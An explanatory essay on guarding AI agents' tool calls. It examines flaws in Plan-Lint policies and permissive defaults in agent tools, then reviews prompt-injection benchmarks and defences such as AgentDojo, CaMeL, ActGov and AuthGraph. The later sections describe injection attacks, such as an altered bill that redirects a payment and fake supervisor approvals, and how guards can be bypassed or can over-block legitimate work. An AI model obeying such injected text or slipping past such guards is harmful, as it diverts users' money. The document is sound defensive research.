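The policy is the longer of two Rego examples in Plan-Lint's guide to policy formats. It allows a plan if every tool is on the list and the plan's risk score is below 0.8. Each violation adds a fixed number to the score: 0.8 for a suspected SQL injection, 0.6 for a transfer above $10,000, and 0.5 for an argument whose name suggests a secret.

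Suppose a plan's only step is a transfer of $50,000. The tool is on the list, but the amount is over the limit, so the policy records a violation of "high" severity and adds 0.6 to the score. No other rule applies, and 0.6 is below 0.8, so the policy allows the plan.

The score doesn't depend on how far the amount exceeds the limit. A transfer of $50 million also scores 0.6 and passes, while two transfers of $10,001 score 1.2 and fail.

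Under Plan-Lint's defaults, a plan with only one violation also passes in most cases. The threshold is 0.8, and only the weight for an unauthorised tool, 0.9, is high enough to fail a plan by itself. A suspected SQL injection has a weight of 0.6 and an excessive amount 0.4.

Plan-Lint also suggests other ways to combine the scores. One takes the highest score, and another takes an average in which severe violations count for more. With the weights from the Rego example, the three methods give different verdicts:

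| Violations in the plan | Sum | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transfer over the limit | 0.6, passes | 0.6, passes | 0.6, passes |
| Two transfers over the limit | 1.2, fails | 0.6, passes | 0.6, passes |
| One SQL injection | 0.8, fails | 0.8, fails | 0.8, fails |
| One SQL injection and one exposed secret | 1.3, fails | 0.8, fails | 0.68, passes |

With the weighted average, a plan that fails for SQL injection would pass if it also exposed a password, because the second, milder violation lowers the average.

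A fourth method multiplies each score by a weight for its category. The Rego example puts excessive transfers under "security", which has a weight of 1.5, so the $50,000 transfer would score 0.9 and fail. The risk-scoring guide puts excessive amounts under "operational", which has a weight of 1.0, so the same transfer would pass. This method also reads the threshold from data sent with the request. Scores cannot exceed 1.0, so a program that could set the threshold to 1.1 would make every plan pass.

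### What happens when someone runs the example

Current versions of OPA should fail to load the policy. Open Policy Agent's *Upgrading to v1.0* explains that, since version 1.0, a rule needs the word `if` before its conditions, and a rule that builds a set also needs `contains`. The example uses `if in two rules and leaves it out of the others. HashiCorp's *OPA Policy Evaluations Fail With Errors* gives the resulting message as "`if` keyword is required before rule body".

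Older versions should reject the file too, because they recognise `if` only when the file imports it, and the example imports only `in`. Running `opa check` would confirm both errors. Open Policy Agent's *use-rego-v1* describes a rule in Regal, a linter for Rego, that finds files in the older syntax.

OPA's developers chose to produce an error because some old rules would otherwise have silently changed meaning. A policy that doesn't load is hard to overlook, and no payment goes out if the surrounding program treats the error as a refusal. The danger is that a developer could repair the file by adding the missing keywords and fixing a function call that tries to join three sets as if they were two arrays. The policy would then load and allow the $50,000 transfer.

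The shorter Rego example would be worse after a similar repair. Its violations have no scores, so the total would stay at zero and the policy would allow any number of transfers of any size.

Plan-Lint's packaged Python check, which runs when OPA is off, might reject the transfer, but it is unclear from the documentation how the risk score affects the status. If any error produces the status ERROR, the check enforces the limit, but the transfer could pass if the status depends on the score.

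The names of the weights may also cause a problem, because Plan-Lint's sample code for calculating a score uses `bound_violation` while the sample YAML policies use `excessive_amount`. A function that looks for `bound_violation` in a policy that uses `excessive_amount` would find no weight for the violation. A developer could settle both questions by linting a plan that contains one transfer over the limit.

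### Refusing outright or adding to a score

The safer design takes the transfer limit out of the score:

```
default allow := false
allow if {
    all_tools_allowed
    count(transfers_over_limit) == 0
    risk_score < 0.8
}
```

Here `transfers_over_limit` is the set of transfers above $10,000. If it has any members, the plan fails regardless of its score. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.8 would also stop the $50,000 transfer, but the transfer would pass again if a colleague raised the threshold to 0.9 to reduce false alarms.

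A score is useful for combining weak evidence. A new payee or a request at three in the morning is not by itself a reason to refuse a refund, but a plan with both might deserve a manager's attention. A plan that breaks a rule the company would never knowingly waive should be refused.

### Defaults that permit

Suppose somebody tries to stop a misbehaving agent by emptying its list of permitted tools. Under the subset test, no plan with any steps could pass. In Waxell, a product for governing agents, the same edit would permit every tool that isn't on a separate list of blocked tools. Waxell's *Tool Allowlist Policy* warns about this and recommends listing a name that matches no tool, such as `__none__`. Waxell also checks tools after each batch of calls, so the first forbidden call may already have run by then.

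*Source code for calute.security.policy* (Zare Chavoshi, 2025) shows that the agent library Calute has the same default as Waxell for an empty list. But if a tool is on both the permitted and the blocked list, Waxell blocks it and Calute permits it. A team that moved its lists from Waxell to Calute could therefore permit tools it had blocked.

In Calute, an agent's own policy also replaces the general one completely. If the general policy blocks `payments.transfer` and somebody gives one agent a policy that blocks only `notify.email`, that agent can make transfers.

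Other defaults apply when the software can't reach a decision. A NeuralTrust plugin removes forbidden tools from an agent's requests, but if it can't parse a request, it lets the request through unchanged. The plugin supports only OpenAI's request format, so a team that switched to another supplier's model might lose the check without noticing.

The AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can ask OPA about each tool call. According to AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, the toolkit refuses the call if OPA fails but runs it if no rule matches. An author who writes rules only for the dangerous tools they know about has therefore written a denylist. One extra line makes refusal the default. The toolkit also has an optional mode for local development that allows every call when the policy file is missing. If a team left that mode on in production, one missing setting would remove the whole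 policy.

### Permitting a step without requiring it

Listing `audit.log` permits an audit step but doesn't require one, as the refund plan showed. To require certain tools, the author has to reverse the subset test. If *R* is the set of required tools and *T* the set of tools in the plan, the plan must satisfy:

*R* ⊆ *T*

Even this test would accept one audit entry for ten transfers. A stricter rule looks for an audit step that depends on each transfer:

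```
deny contains "transfer without an audit entry" if {
    some t in input.plan.steps
    t.tool == "payments.transfer"
    not audited(t.id)
}

audited(id) if {
    some a in input.plan.steps
    a.tool == "audit.log"
    id in a.depends_on
}
```

### Text patterns that miss attacks and block ordinary work

The longer Rego example searches database queries for four pieces of text that suggest SQL injection. It first converts the query to lower case, but two of the four include capitals, so they can never match. One of these is `'; DROP`, the start of a command that deletes a table, so the rule would report nothing if an attacker used that command.

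Another pattern, `1=1`, does work, but it is easy to avoid by writing `2=2` or adding spaces. A plan containing the harmless condition `tier1=1` would also fail, because the pattern matches it and a suspected injection scores 0.8.

The patterns in the sample YAML policy have similar problems. "secret" matches "secretary", "ssn" matches a column called `businessname`, and "--" matches an email with two hyphens in place of a dash. "creditCard" misses "credit card".

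The Rego example also flags any argument whose name includes "key". This would catch `idempotency_key`, which many payment systems use to avoid making the same payment twice. But the rule checks only argument names, so it would miss a password in the `body` of an email.

The AI SDK's documentation calls rules about the content of text a weak fit for a policy engine and recommends a separate moderation step for them. Exact comparisons, such as an amount against a limit, suit a policy engine much better.

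### Plans that must pass and plans that must fail

Plan-Lint's *Policy Authoring Guide* recommends testing a policy with both good and bad plans. Its example policy has a rule against reading sensitive files. One test passes if a plan to read a password file produces a violation, and another passes if a plan to read an ordinary temporary file produces none.

The first test checks only that the policy records a violation. A similar test for the $50,000 transfer would succeed, because the policy does record a violation before it allows the plan. The test should check the verdict:

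```
test_large_transfer_refused if {
    not allow with input as {"plan": {"steps": [{
        "id": "step1",
        "tool": "payments.transfer",
        "parameters": {"amount": 50000}
    }]}}
}
```

This test fails with the original scoring, which alerts the author to the problem. Other tests should use amounts close to the limit. The policy should allow a transfer of exactly $10,000 and deny one of $10,000.01. The author should also test the text "50,000", because Rego can't convert text with a comma to a number, so it would get past the limit just as a placeholder does.

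OPA's `opa test` command runs such tests without the agent, and the AI SDK's documentation recommends running it in the build pipeline. The documentation's sample policy omits `if`, so the first run under OPA 1.0 would produce an error.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

Even fifty tests can miss a fault in a policy. Mutation testing measures how well the tests catch faults by introducing some deliberately. A program or a person changes one detail of the policy and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they don't cover that detail.

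| Deliberate change | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Raise the limit from $10,000 to $100,000 | A transfer of $50,000 must be refused |
| Change "more than $10,000" to "$10,000 or more" | A transfer of exactly $10,000 must pass |
| Delete the check on tool names | A plan with an unlisted tool must be refused |
| Replace the refusal with 0.6 points | A transfer of $50,000 must be refused |

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) recommends mutation tests for logic-based policies, along with test scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules. Outside authors help because someone who forgot amounts given as text when writing the rule will probably forget them again when writing the tests.

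### Reviewing a change to the policy

Plan-Lint's authoring guide suggests starting each policy file with its version, author and date. A company can also require a second person to approve changes, as it would for a payment. But a reviewer who sees the threshold go from 0.8 to 0.9 can't easily tell which plans will now pass. The company can help by running last month's plans through both versions and showing the reviewer every plan whose verdict changes.

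The AI SDK also has a shadow mode, which records how a new policy would have handled each call but approves them all. The documentation recommends starting there because the first version of a policy "almost always denies things you did not mean to". For payments, shadow mode is safe only while another control can still block them. It is also much better at finding mistaken refusals than mistaken permissions, because the log can show that a policy wrongly permits a $50,000 transfer only if an agent proposes one.

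### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Tests cover only the amounts somebody thought to try. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, can check all amounts at once. The policy's author describes the policy, adds a condition that breaks the company's requirement, and uses the solver to check whether both can be true at the same time.

In this example the requirement is that no transfer may exceed $10,000, and the policy is the scoring rule from Plan-Lint:

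```
(declare-const amount Real)
(define-fun score () Real
    (ite (> amount 10000.0) 0.6 0.0))

(assert (< score 0.8))         ; the policy allows the plan
(assert (> amount 10000.0))    ; the transfer breaks the limit
(check-sat)
```

The third line gives a score of 0.6 to amounts above $10,000 and zero to others. The solver returns `sat` (satisfiable) and can supply an amount that meets both conditions, such as $10,001. This gives the author a specific plan that the policy wrongly allows.

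If the author replaces the score with an outright refusal, the first condition becomes `(<= amount 10000.0)`. No number is both at most 10,000 and more than 10,000, so the solver returns `unsat`. This proves, as no number of tests could, that the corrected rule allows no amount above the limit.

The proof applies only to the description the solver received, in which the amount is always a number. It doesn't cover an amount given as the text "50,000" or as a placeholder. The solver also checks only stated requirements, so if none of them limits the daily total, it won't flag five transfers of $10,000.

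### Company rules that resist coding

Some rules are hard to code because they depend on facts that aren't in the tool call. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) divided a fictional airline's written policy by hand into 43 requirements. The policy comes from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Software could check 14 of the requirements from the tool call alone, such as the maximum of five passengers per booking.

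The other 29 depend on something that happened earlier. According to the paper's catalogue, ten of these need only information from the company's records, such as whether any flight in a booking has already taken place. A gateway that could look up bookings could enforce these ten. The remaining 19 depend at least partly on the conversation. For example, the agent must list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it, and it must not offer compensation unless the customer asks.

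A company can make some of these rules easier to code by changing its process. If the customer has to press a button to confirm a refund, the system can store the amount and account they confirmed, and a rule can compare both with the tool call. A button doesn't help with a requirement to confirm the facts of a complaint before paying compensation, because somebody still has to judge whether the facts support the complaint.

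### A model that judges each call

Kang and colleagues' system, PolicyGuard, uses a second language model for these judgements. When the agent calls a tool that would change something, such as a booking, the program pauses the call. The second model receives the proposed call, the full written policy, a checklist for that tool and the conversation so far. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it returns an explanation of what is missing to the agent. Calls that only read data skip the check.

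The researchers tested it on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 of them and make a change in the other 26. They ran each task four times and counted it as a success only if all four runs succeeded. They also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system of Python checks that have no access to the conversation.

| Agent's model | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
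|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Most of PolicyGuard's improvement came from refusals. With PolicyGuard, all three agents succeeded on all 24 refusal tasks. GPT 5.4 succeeded on five of the 26 tasks that required a change, with or without PolicyGuard. ToolGuard did badly with Sonnet because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

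When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist, none of the 104 runs of the tasks that required a change succeeded.

The evidence from other fields is weaker. PolicyGuard raised the number of successes by one task out of 114 in each of retail and telecoms. The gain was smallest for the agent that did best without a guard, so newer models may benefit less.

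PolicyGuard makes mistakes that a coded rule would not. In one case it rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the customer had not replied with the single word "yes". In another it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the booking system then rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low.

False claims can also weaken a guard that relies on a model's judgment. When simulated customers falsely said that a supervisor had approved their requests, the number of refusal tasks the guarded agent completed fell from 24 to 21. Without a guard, the agent completed 18 whether or not customers made the claim. A false claim can't change a $10,000 limit written in code, so a finance team should keep its limits in code even if a model judges the conversation.

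The checklist has its own errors, because a language model wrote it from the airline's policy. Kang and colleagues compared the two and found that the checklist covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, eight partly and one not at all. It also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of the policy's four. PolicyGuard still receives the full policy, which limits the effect of these errors. A company that had a model translate its payment rules into code would have no such backup, so a person would have to compare every number with the original.

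The extra model calls added an average of 13 to 45 seconds per task, depending on the model. A customer waiting for a refund might accept that delay, but a policy engine is far faster.

### Logic rules, scores and a model compared

Ravindran and Deochake's ToolGuardian makes it possible to compare three ways of applying a policy. It collects facts about each tool, such as whether it reads sensitive data or sends anything over the network. It then gives the same facts to a set of logic rules, a program that uses risk scores and hand-written conditions, and a language model with written instructions.

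The first test was deciding whether to admit a tool at all. The researchers used eight ordinary tools and eight malicious variants with unchanged descriptions. Using facts from the descriptions and from running the tools, all three methods judged 14 of the 16 correctly.

Adding facts from the tools' source code made the results worse. The logic rules and the model each judged 13 of the 16 tools correctly, and the scoring program judged 11 correctly. The scoring program rejected all eight malicious tools but also five of the eight ordinary ones, because useful tools often have powerful functions in their code.

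The second test had 20 scenarios in which an agent planned to use one or more tools. In one, a database tool and a project-management tool are each acceptable alone, but the agent would use them together to send customer records to an outside service. All three methods judged all 20 scenarios correctly. The researchers had designed the scenarios together with the rules, so they treat this as evidence that the three methods implement the same policy, not as a forecast of how the methods would perform in a company.

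They then removed parts of the policy and left the facts unchanged. Without its rules about combinations, the scoring program allowed four dangerous workflows, and its result fell to 16 out of 20. Without the explicit rules in its prompt, the model's result fell to 15 because it blocked four harmless scenarios and allowed one dangerous one.

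## How many attacks tool restrictions stop, and how much useful work they block

Researchers test defences by running an agent in a simulated office or bank and hiding an attacker's instructions in the data it reads. They count how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent still completes. Both numbers matter because a defence that refused every tool call would stop every attack but also block the useful work that depends on tools.

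### AgentDojo and its simulated bank

Most of these experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the set of simulated tasks from which Lilienthal and Hong took their examples. It has four environments: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The bank has 11 tools and 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a text file. It also has nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

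AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which makes 144 test cases, and the four environments together have 629. AgentDojo now has over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

The attacker puts text in data that the agent has to read for the user's task. In the main attack, this text is written to look like an important message from the user, with an instruction to carry out the attacker's task first.

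After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to see what the agent did. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because the text that misled the agent might mislead the judge too. They report the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

### A new tool list for each request

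One of the first defences tested on AgentDojo was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model selects the tools that the user's request requires. The agent can use only those tools for the rest of the task. If the user wants a summary of their emails, for example, the agent gets a tool for reading email but none for sending it.

With GPT-4o, the filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 7.5%. Without a defence, it was 48% in one of the paper's tables and 58% in another. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o and reports a fall from 40% to 6%. When there was no attack, the filter also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 79% to 66%. Under attack, that share rose from 54% to 61%, probably because fewer attacks distracted the agent from the user's task.

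With the tool filter, the model writes a new allowlist for each request, whereas a finance team using Plan-Lint would write one list for all of an agent's plans. Debenedetti and colleagues chose AgentDojo's tools by working out which ones the user tasks need, so a fixed list for an agent that does all 16 banking tasks would have to include nearly all 11 tools and would block almost nothing. To get results like the filter's, a team would need a separate short list for each kind of request.

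### When the attack needs only the task's own tools

The filter works well on AgentDojo because many user tasks only read data, while the attacks have to send or change something. It fails when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as they are in 17% of the test cases.

Paying a bill is an example. The agent needs `read_file` to read the bill and `send_money` to pay it. Suppose an attacker has altered the bill to include a different account number:

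| | Genuine bill | Altered bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent uses | `read_file`, `send_money` | `read_file`, `send_money` |
| Amount | $120 | $120 |
| Recipient | The electricity company | The attacker |
| Tool list | Passes | Passes |
| $1,000 limit | Passes | Passes |

The 17% of cases in which the attack needed no other tool roughly account for the attacks that got through. If attacks succeeded in 48% of those cases and in none of the others, the overall rate would be 0.17 × 48%, or about 8%, close to the measured 7.5%. The filter seems to have stopped nearly every attack that needed another tool and few of the rest. The share of attacks it can't stop is probably higher for a payment agent, because the agent needs the same tool the attacker wants to use.

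Debenedetti and colleagues describe two other weaknesses. If an agent handles several tasks in one conversation, hidden text could instruct it to wait for a task that comes with the tools the attack needs. An attacker also needs no extra tools if the goal is only to change the agent's answer, for instance by adding text to a hotel listing that instructs the model to recommend that hotel.

### Tasks that an agent cannot plan in advance

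The filter also fails when the agent can't know which tools it will need until it has started. AgentDojo hardly tests this, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life, all of which require such changes. It combines them with 28 attacker goals to make 560 test cases.

AgentDyn has no separate set of banking tasks, but the agent has banking tools in all three areas. In one scenario, the agent tries to pay more than $500, and the bank asks for a one-time password sent by email. The agent then needs a tool for reading email, which it had no reason to list when the user asked it to pay a bill.

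With GPT-4o, the tool filter reduced the share of successful attacks from 38% with no defence to 4%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 8%. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the filter reduced completed tasks from 60% to under 2% (one task out of 60). Li and colleagues found that the filter usually removed tools that looked unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential.

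The researchers told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so nobody could approve a missing tool. A finance team might lose less work if a person reviewed refusals. A fixed list that included the email tool would also avoid this failure, but it would let through more attacks that use email.

### Fixing the plan first or judging each call

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's two-model defence, turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything else. It then restricts where data can go as the program runs. ACE similarly has the agent write an abstract plan first and match its steps to actual tools later.

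Progent judges each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and it updates those rules as the agent works. ActGov also judges each call, using more information about its context. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, compared all four on half of the test cases from each benchmark. Their results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro were:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
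|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 6.1% | 77% | 8.6% |
| CaMeL | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ACE | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 82% | 0.8% | 22% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 76% | 0% | 60% | 0.7% |

CaMeL and ACE stopped every attack but completed few tasks, and none on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues also found that CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any model. They attribute this to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't respond to unexpected events such as the bank's request for a password.

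CaMeL's zeros may also partly reflect missing or poorly written policies. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because the defense needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. The same paper classes 18 of the 60 AgentDyn requests as fully specified, and CaMeL failed on those too, so vague requests can't be the whole explanation.

Judging each call doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish its work. With Progent, the agent completed more tasks on AgentDojo than it did with ActGov, but it completed only 22% of tasks on AgentDyn. According to Li and colleagues, Progent has trouble assigning the right permissions when there are many tools. Its mistakes accumulate over a long task until it blocks almost every tool the agent needs.

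The figures depend heavily on who runs the test. With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL completed 48% of AgentDojo's tasks in the test by Wang and colleagues but 31% in the one by Zhang and colleagues. Progent's results under attack differed even more, at 3% in Wang's test and 34% in Zhang's. Zhang's team used only half the cases and adapted CaMeL to its own software, which may explain some of the gap.

### How ActGov reaches a decision

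When an agent proposes a tool call, ActGov first converts the call and its context into a set of facts, each with a fixed list of possible values. For the altered bill, a simplified set of facts might be:

```
permission_granted:    yes
has_outbound_tag:      yes
recipient.target_role: payment_payee
recipient.provenance:  untrusted_injected_content
```

The first two facts mean that the user's task permits the tool and that the tool sends something outward, both of which ordinary code can determine. The last two describe the recipient argument's purpose and where its value came from, and ActGov uses a language model to choose them from the fixed lists. Code can also combine simpler facts into new ones.

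ActGov then applies three kinds of rule:

- **Task permissions** limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request requires. This part resembles the tool filter's list.
- **Fixed prohibitions** apply whatever the task is. One refuses a call if its target comes from untrusted injected text. Another, for AgentDyn, refuses to let the agent read an account balance before paying a bill unless the task calls for it. A similar rule would refuse the unused balance lookup in Plan-Lint's refund plan.
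- **Conditional requirements** apply when the agent needs more authority to go ahead. For example, if the model made up an argument itself, a rule can require approval before the call runs.

The call runs only if the task permits it and it breaks none of the other rules. Ordinary code makes this decision.

In the main experiments, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of failures. It revised them over ten rounds with human review. Before the rules go into use, a solver looks for a counterexample, in which the verdict *v* on a possible set of facts *r* follows the policy but breaks a security requirement:

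*valid*(*r*) ∧ *policy*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*requirement*(*r*, *v*)

If the solver finds one, the rules need another revision.

Finding none proves that the rules handle the facts correctly, but the facts may be wrong. In the bill example, the account number comes from the file containing the bill that the user told the agent to pay, so the model could reasonably label it `trusted_task_artifact`, another permitted value. The ban on injected text would then not apply. Choosing from a fixed list gives the model less room for error than deciding whether to make the payment, but one wrong label can still let a payment through.

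### How much work ActGov blocks

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models. On AgentDyn, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded with any of them, and on AgentDojo none did. ActGov's effect on completed work varied by model. When there was no attack, Qwen3.6-flash completed the same share of AgentDyn tasks with and without ActGov, while DeepSeek-v4-pro's share fell from 77% to 60% with ActGov.

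The percentages for DeepSeek-v4-pro under attack correspond to these counts, out of 280 AgentDyn test cases:

| | No defence | ActGov | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 24 | 2 | 22 fewer |
| User tasks completed | 204 | 143 | 61 fewer |

ActGov therefore blocked almost three useful tasks for every attack it stopped, even though every case included an attack. In a real finance department, most requests would include none, so ActGov would block far more useful tasks for each attack stopped. Using it could still be worthwhile if a clerk can handle a refused refund in five minutes and a successful attack costs $50,000.

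ActGov's rules also work poorly on unfamiliar tasks. The agent completed 10% of AgentDyn tasks under the AgentDojo rules, and 22% of AgentDojo tasks under the AgentDyn rules. No attack succeeded in either test, because the rules blocked nearly every action they didn't cover. A finance team that added a new type of payment could expect many blocked actions until it extended the rules.

Removing human review probably makes the rules stricter too. In a separate test on AgentDyn, language models wrote the rules alone over five rounds, with half the usual training data. The agent completed 53% of the tasks with the best of the three rule sets and about 30% with the other two. The number of rounds and the amount of data changed along with the review, so the test can't isolate the value of the human reviewers.

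The paper doesn't report results for banking separately. The researchers also didn't test the three kinds of rule separately, so the results don't show how much of ActGov's protection comes from its task permissions, the part closest to an allowlist.

### Restricting where a value may come from

Wang and colleagues tested tool names separately from arguments. In their system, AuthGraph, a planner given only the user's request and the list of tools creates a graph of the expected tool calls and the permitted source of each important argument. Another model creates a second graph from what the agent actually does, and a checker compares the two.

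Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. The first graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search. An attacker has put the fake code EVIL-123 in a hotel listing, and the agent tries to book that flight. The booking tool is permitted, but the code came from the hotel search, so AuthGraph should block the call. The same kind of rule could cover the account number for a refund.

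If the agent has to adapt its plan, AuthGraph's planner can add steps after seeing a result, but only with tools from a list it chose in advance. This helps with tasks that the tool filter can't handle. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 51% of AgentDyn's tasks using AuthGraph, compared with 53% without a defence.

On AgentDojo, the researchers removed parts of AuthGraph to see what each contributed. The table combines those results with their test of the tool filter, also with GPT-4o:

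| Restriction | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% |
| Tool filter | 6% | 66% |
| AuthGraph without source checks | 18% | 77% |
| AuthGraph with source checks | 1% | 76% |

AuthGraph's checks on tool names reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 18%. Adding checks on the source of each argument reduced it to 1% and lowered completed work by only one percentage point. The tool filter stopped more attacks than AuthGraph's name checks alone because AuthGraph lets a model accept an unlisted tool as a harmless extra step, such as looking at a calendar. This is also why AuthGraph blocks less useful work.

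The source check may be less reliable than the flight example suggests. If AuthGraph can't find a value in the approved source by matching text, a language model decides whether to allow it. The instructions printed in the paper have the model block a value only if it can quote an injected sentence that calls for it, but the model is given only results from the approved source. In the flight example, the injected sentence is in the hotel listing, so a model that followed these instructions would apparently let the fake code through.

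The source check also can't stop the payment for the altered bill, because the agent took the account number from that file, as the user told it to. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks of this kind from their results because the user chose to trust the source. They estimate that about 40% of AgentDyn's tasks involve such a choice, although only two of 60 samples produced an attack that AuthGraph missed. The company would still lose the money in such an attack, though the exclusion may be fair when judging whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

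These checks also take time. The average task took 5.3 seconds without a defence, 7.0 with the tool filter, 9.9 with AuthGraph and 49 with CaMeL.

### Mistakes before the call that a guard checks

Some experiments measure whether agents follow company rules when nobody is attacking them. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) compare their earlier system, PolicyGuard, with PolicyGuide, which follows a whole procedure. PolicyGuard checks a call only when the agent is about to change something. PolicyGuide turns the company's policy into a graph of steps, tracks the agent's position in it, and provides the next step.

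The researchers used GPT 5.4 and again required success in all four runs of a task:

| Customer-service tasks | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecoms | 19% | 20% | 61% |

A plausible cause of the large gain in telecoms is that more than half of the requirements in the telecoms policy depend on the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two policies. An agent may have to diagnose a fault, give the customer an instruction and confirm that it worked, all without changing any company record, and PolicyGuard never checks those steps.

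This supports checking a whole procedure when the order of steps matters, but PolicyGuide's design is poorly suited to blocking payments. It removes only the first unauthorised change the agent attempts after each customer message, so an agent that ignored the advice and immediately tried again could make the change. On airline requests that the agent should refuse, PolicyGuide succeeded on 22 of 24 tasks, while PolicyGuard succeeded on all 24.

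### Simulated tools and familiar attacks

All these results come from simulations that count successful attacks but not the money lost, so an attack that steals $5 counts the same as one that steals $50,000. The simulated bank also has no fraud team, daily limit or customers who report problems.

Most of the attacks are familiar. Without any defence, the standard attack on AgentDyn succeeded 5.0% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Li and colleagues wrote attacks to suit each scenario, the rates rose to 5.6% and 3.0%. They suspect that developers have trained newer models on the standard attack texts, and describe their own attacks as relatively weak against these models. The rates could therefore be low because the models are safer, because the attacks are weak, or both.

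ActGov's labels and some of AuthGraph's checks depend on how a model interprets text that the attacker may have written, so better attacks could worsen these systems' results. A strict tool list doesn't have this weakness.

Most of the researchers were also testing their own systems. ActGov, AuthGraph and PolicyGuide each report the best overall results for their own system. Three AgentDyn researchers had also worked on DRIFT, which combines an initial plan with checks during execution. In AgentDyn's tests with GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30% of the tasks, more than the tool filter, CaMeL or Progent.

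There appears to be no published evaluation of Plan-Lint and no field study of allowlists in finance departments. The tool filter's 7.5% is not a substitute, since a fixed list works differently and Plan-Lint also checks amounts. A researcher could test this directly by having an agent write its plans for AgentDojo's 144 banking cases in advance, then checking them against lists of different lengths, with and without limits on amounts. This would be fairly cheap, since running all 629 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024.

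A test with simulated attacks would show which ones get through, but not how often a company's list of permitted tools would block genuine refunds. To measure that, a finance team would have to record every blocked plan and have someone check whether the payment should have gone ahead.
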